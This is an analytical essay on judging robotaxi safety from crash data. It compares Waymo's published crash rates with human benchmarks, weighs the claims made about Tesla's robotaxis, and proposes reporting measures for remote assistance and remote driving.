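A safety case argues in advance that a car will be safe enough, and that argument can be tested against crash records once the car is in service. Since 2021 NHTSA has required American companies to report crashes, but not mileage. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies do not. Waymo is therefore the only company whose crash rate outsiders can check properly.

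### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver aboard in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It takes its own crashes from its reports to NHTSA and the human ones from police records, leaving out freeways. It weights the human rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to account for the about 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police.

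| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
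| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 13 | 286 | 0.05 (0.03 to 0.08) | 1.06 | 95% (92% to 98%) |

The rates and reductions are Waymo's. The counts and intervals are calculated from them, assuming the human rates are exact. There were only three serious crashes, but human drivers would have had about 58, so the interval still excludes a reduction of less than 85%.

The newest peer-reviewed version of this comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, covers far fewer miles (56.7 million). In it, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues split the crashes into 11 types. Waymo applies the same methods to its newer data, so reviewers have examined the methods but not the latest figures.

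The reduction varies greatly by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of them another vehicle probably hit the Waymo.

### An independent check

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the same insurance institute, used a different method. They started with 1,692 reports to NHTSA from all companies between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates, crashes on private land and cases where a person was driving left 736 crashes. The three then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported such a crash to the police, and at least two of them had to agree.

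Of the crashes, 22% met or might have met that test. Driverless Waymos were involved in 64 of these over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same cities was 4.06, so the Waymo rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%).

Reading the descriptions greatly affects the comparison. Before this step, the sample included 372 driverless Waymo crashes, or about 7.4 per million miles. Comparing that rate directly with the police records would suggest that Waymo's cars crash nearly twice as often as people do.

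The study also had too few crashes to settle some questions. Human drivers hit other vehicles from behind about 11 times as often per mile as Waymos did. Waymos were hit from behind at 0.60 times the human rate, but the interval of 0.35 to 1.03 includes the possibility of no difference. Three Waymo crashes involved cyclists, a number consistent with anything from a 62% reduction to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo's larger data set shows an 86% reduction in cyclist injury crashes.

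The two analyses differ most in their crash rates for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap. Much of the rest is probably because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars mostly drive.

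Waymo's approach seems fairer, since a quiet suburb is a poor comparison for a city centre, but Waymo's conclusion does not depend on that approach. Its current injury rates are still 47% to 63% below the unadjusted human rates that Teoh and colleagues found in the four cities they studied. That comparison is biased against Waymo, because it counts every alleged injury for Waymo but only police-reported injuries for human drivers. The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes is therefore strong, but the size of the reduction depends on the benchmark.

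### Empty cars and average drivers

A crash is less likely to injure someone when the car is empty, because there are fewer people to injure. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. In the institute's sample, 15 of the 33 crashes with people in the Waymo caused an injury or might have, compared with 6 of the 31 with an empty car. If every car had been occupied and the share had stayed at 15 in 33, the reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74% instead of 81%.

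Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer to the claim that empty cars explain the result, but empty miles still raise the number of crashes per passenger mile. If a robotaxi drives two miles for every mile it carries somebody, its injury crashes per passenger mile are about 64% below those of a person driving their own car, rather than 82%. The adjustment is smaller for people who would otherwise have taken a taxi, because human taxi drivers also cover empty miles.

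Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars without modern safety features. Waymo argues that the average is what its cars replace. It also cites a 25-million-mile study by the insurer Swiss Re, done in collaboration with Waymo. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than those for cars from 2018 to 2021, so vehicle age accounts for little of the difference. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder test, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

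Analysts have also criticized Waymo's cars for driving only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Comparing them with human drivers in the same cities addresses much of this problem, but the results provide little evidence about places with snow. The comparison covers only surface streets, so it excludes the freeway construction zones that Waymos entered in Phoenix and the Bay Area.

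### How many miles it takes to show that deaths are rarer

Deaths are so rare that even 271 million miles may not be enough. If fatal crashes happen at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is

e^(−r × n).

If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death falls to 5% when r × n is about 3. After n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. A higher rate is possible, but it would produce no deaths in n miles less than one time in 20.

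*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate at 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022, and between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. To show a rate no worse than 1.2, a company would need

3 ÷ 0.000000012 = 250 million miles

without a death. At 1.4 it would need 214 million, and at 1.1 about 273 million.

Waymo has driven that far, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025 a speeding car hit six vehicles in a line waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo. A passenger in another car died, according to Highways News' *San Francisco*. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Boing Boing (2025) reported that another vehicle then struck and killed the rider and drove off.

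Neither account blames the Waymo. Both crashes still belong in the comparison, because the human figures also include drivers who did nothing wrong.

With two events, the upper bound is about 6.3/n instead of 3/n. If these were Waymo's only fatal crashes by June 2026, the bound is 2.3 per 100 million miles. The national death rate is a poor benchmark because it includes freeways and counts people killed, while Waymo's record counts vehicles involved. Figures in the institute's study allow a closer comparison. On surface streets in the same cities, 4,895 human drivers were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

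At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. Waymo's two is much lower, but even if its true rate were the same as the human one, chance would produce two or fewer about 6% of the time. The reduction in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, but Waymo itself says that it has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

### What the reports support about Tesla

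Commentators and Tesla have both drawn conclusions from far fewer miles. In July 2026, Tesla told investors that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without a safety monitor and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Motorhead counts three driverless Tesla crashes a month from May to July, so the claim depends on what "notable" means. If it means a crash serious enough to deploy an airbag, human drivers would average 0.6 such crashes in 380,000 miles by Waymo's benchmark. They would have a 54% chance of having none, so Tesla's record would be no better than one would expect from ordinary drivers.

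The critics' figures have problems too. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) counts 14 crashes from a period when the cars mostly carried safety monitors. *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) repeats an estimate that this was one crash every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the human rate. An earlier TechSpot calculation compared one Tesla crash per 55,000 miles with one police-reported human crash per 500,000.

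The human figure in TechSpot's comparison appears to count crashes, but a fleet's record counts its crashed vehicles. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash and two crashed vehicles. Waymo's page gives both national rates for 2022: 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the second rate, or one crashed vehicle every 300,000 miles, reduces TechSpot's gap from nine times to between five and six. Tesla's reports also include bumps that most people would never report to the police, although this should inflate its count less than it did in Waymo's older data, because NHTSA raised its damage threshold in June 2025. However, a monitor was aboard Tesla's vehicles and may have prevented other crashes.

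The driverless record is more relevant. Motorhead counts 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles up to September 2026, or about 12 per million miles, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 18. Human drivers in the institute's study had a rate of 4.06, which Tesla would match if human drivers would have reported only eight of the 24 crashes. Nobody seems to have sorted Tesla's crashes as Teoh and colleagues sorted the earlier ones. The mileage is also uncertain, because TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put the total at one million miles in early September. The fleet would have had to drive almost another million miles that month to reach Motorhead's figure. That is possible for a fast-growing fleet, but if it drove less, the crash rate was higher.

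Individual entries can also mislead. After a Model Y drove over a pothole in Dallas at 29 mph, a passenger reported seeking medical care. The federal data list this as a collision with a fixed object and a minor injury with hospitalisation, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in the Cybercab's first two months. Only four happened in driverless taxi service, all at about 8 km/h or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two crashes with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver aboard.

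Tesla's reported driverless crashes rose from three a month to nine in August and six in September, but the fleet was also driving much further, and some of the crashes were very minor. The reports do not yet show whether the cars crash more or less often than human drivers. Espeland (2026), an NHTSA presentation on 1,493 crashes of automated vehicles, states that "no safety claims are being made". Because mileage data are missing, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the share of crashes of each type, and states that these shares do not show how often crashes happen.

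### What a small remote-driving trial can establish

The federal data are even less useful for remote driving. NHTSA requires reports of certain crashes involving an ADS or a Level 2 driver-assistance system, so crashes of a car that a person is driving remotely with neither system in use appear not to need reporting. A company like Vay could provide the missing data by publishing its crashes and the miles its cars travel with nobody inside.

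It would need a lot of miles. Suppose a remote-driving trial covered 14,292 km, the distance in the study of Vay's trainees, without a single crash. That is 8,880 miles, so the upper bound would be

3 ÷ 8,880 ≈ 338 crashes per million miles,

or 83 times the police-reported rate for human drivers. An average driver would have a 96% chance of covering the same distance without such a crash. To show that remote drivers crash no more often than other people, the trial would have to continue without a crash for about 740,000 miles (1.2 million km). If a safety driver sat in the car, even that would be evidence only about the two people together.

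The same distance is enough to estimate the rate of more common events. The trainees' 183 interventions put the true rate between about one every 68 km and one every 91 km. A company with a small fleet can therefore learn much more from frequent events than from crashes, if those events are related to danger.

### What nobody knows about remote help

A robotaxi's crash rate reflects the performance of both its ADS and its remote staff. An earlier paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues correctly describes Waymo's service as having no human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely", but remote assistants still answer the cars' requests for guidance. The combined rate is what matters to a pedestrian, but it does not show what would happen if each assistant covered twice as many cars or if no assistants were available.

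All seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their staff intervene, and outsiders cannot work it out from the number of staff. If Waymo's 70 assistants on duty answered requests nonstop, at 30 seconds each, they would handle about 1.4 million a week, or one every three miles at 4 million miles a week. If they spent 1% of their time on requests, they would handle one every 280 miles. Both rates are consistent with what Waymo has published.

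Crash rates alone don't show how much a company's cars depend on remote help. Two fleets could have the same crash rate even if one requests help every 100 miles and the other every 10,000. The first would depend much more on its staff and would probably suffer more in a blackout. When a fleet's crash rate falls, the rate alone also doesn't show whether the improvement comes from better software or more help.

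The missing figures also prevent a fair comparison of remote driving with remote assistance. Three of Tesla's five remotely driven crashes have happened since it began removing safety monitors. If all three are among the 24 driverless crashes, a remote driver was in control in one-eighth of them. To match the ADS's crash rate, remote drivers would have had to cover an eighth of the driverless miles, or 250,000. At no more than 10 mph, that would take at least 25,000 hours, far too many for something used only as a last resort. Remote driving almost certainly had more crashes per mile. But remote drivers take over in awkward places where the ADS has already failed, so a fair comparison would need the number of takeovers and where they happened.

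Teoh and colleagues found that one category in NHTSA's records covered both remote driving and remote assistance. Every driverless crash in that category came from Cruise, while Waymo, which also uses remote assistants, listed no operator. Cruise's crashes were about twice as likely as Waymo's to be serious enough for a police report, but the difference could be due to its cars, streets or reporting as easily as its remote staff.

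### Measures that would allow a comparison

| What companies should report | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Requests per 1,000 miles, and how many were still open when the answer came | How much the cars depend on people |
| Wrong answers, and how many the ADS accepted | Whether the ADS protects against bad advice |
| Response times, including the slowest 1% | Whether there are enough staff at the worst moments |
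| Connection losses per hour, and how long each lasted | How often the car must cope without its staff |
| Remote-driving takeovers and miles | The crash rate of remote driving itself |

These figures would need common definitions. Waymo's cars sometimes send requests when they could continue without help, so a raw count would make them look more dependent than cars that wait until they are stuck. To count wrong answers, someone would have to check a random sample against the recorded video. If a reviewer checked 1,000 answers and found five mistakes, the true error rate would probably be between 0.2% and 1.2%. If the reviewer found none, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound at 0.3%. A company could run this check every month, whereas learning about deaths takes years.

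A low number of requests is not always good, because a car that fails to recognise a closed lane sends no request about it. Regulators would need to consider the request rate alongside crashes and traffic violations. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to make their cars send fewer requests than they should.

Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA separate remote driving from remote assistance, record who or what was in control immediately before impact, and require monthly mileage for each location and way of operating. In 2026, NHTSA asked for approval to continue its crash reporting for another three years. The renewal would be a convenient time to add these fields. California's reporting shows that collecting more detail is practical. The state's regulator already publishes Waymo's rides and empty miles, and it received a count of every long stop after the San Francisco blackout.

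### Harms without a crash

Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records do not list vehicles that had no contact. If a Waymo stops suddenly, the crash counts if the car behind hits it, but not if that car swerves and hits a cyclist instead. The human figures omit such crashes too, but the omission matters more if robotaxis stop in unusual places more often than people do.

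The rates above also leave out delays to emergency crews. If a patient had died because of the 40-minute ambulance delay during the San Francisco blackout, the death would not appear in any of them. Companies should report how many minutes per million miles their cars block a lane, a fire station or an emergency vehicle. Cities could check these reports against their own dispatch records.

Crash data also omit illegal passes of stopped school buses unless the car hits someone. A comparison with human drivers may be possible in Austin, where cameras on the buses record everyone who passes illegally. If the school district also counted the vehicles that stopped correctly, it could compare how often Waymos and human drivers break the rule at the same buses.
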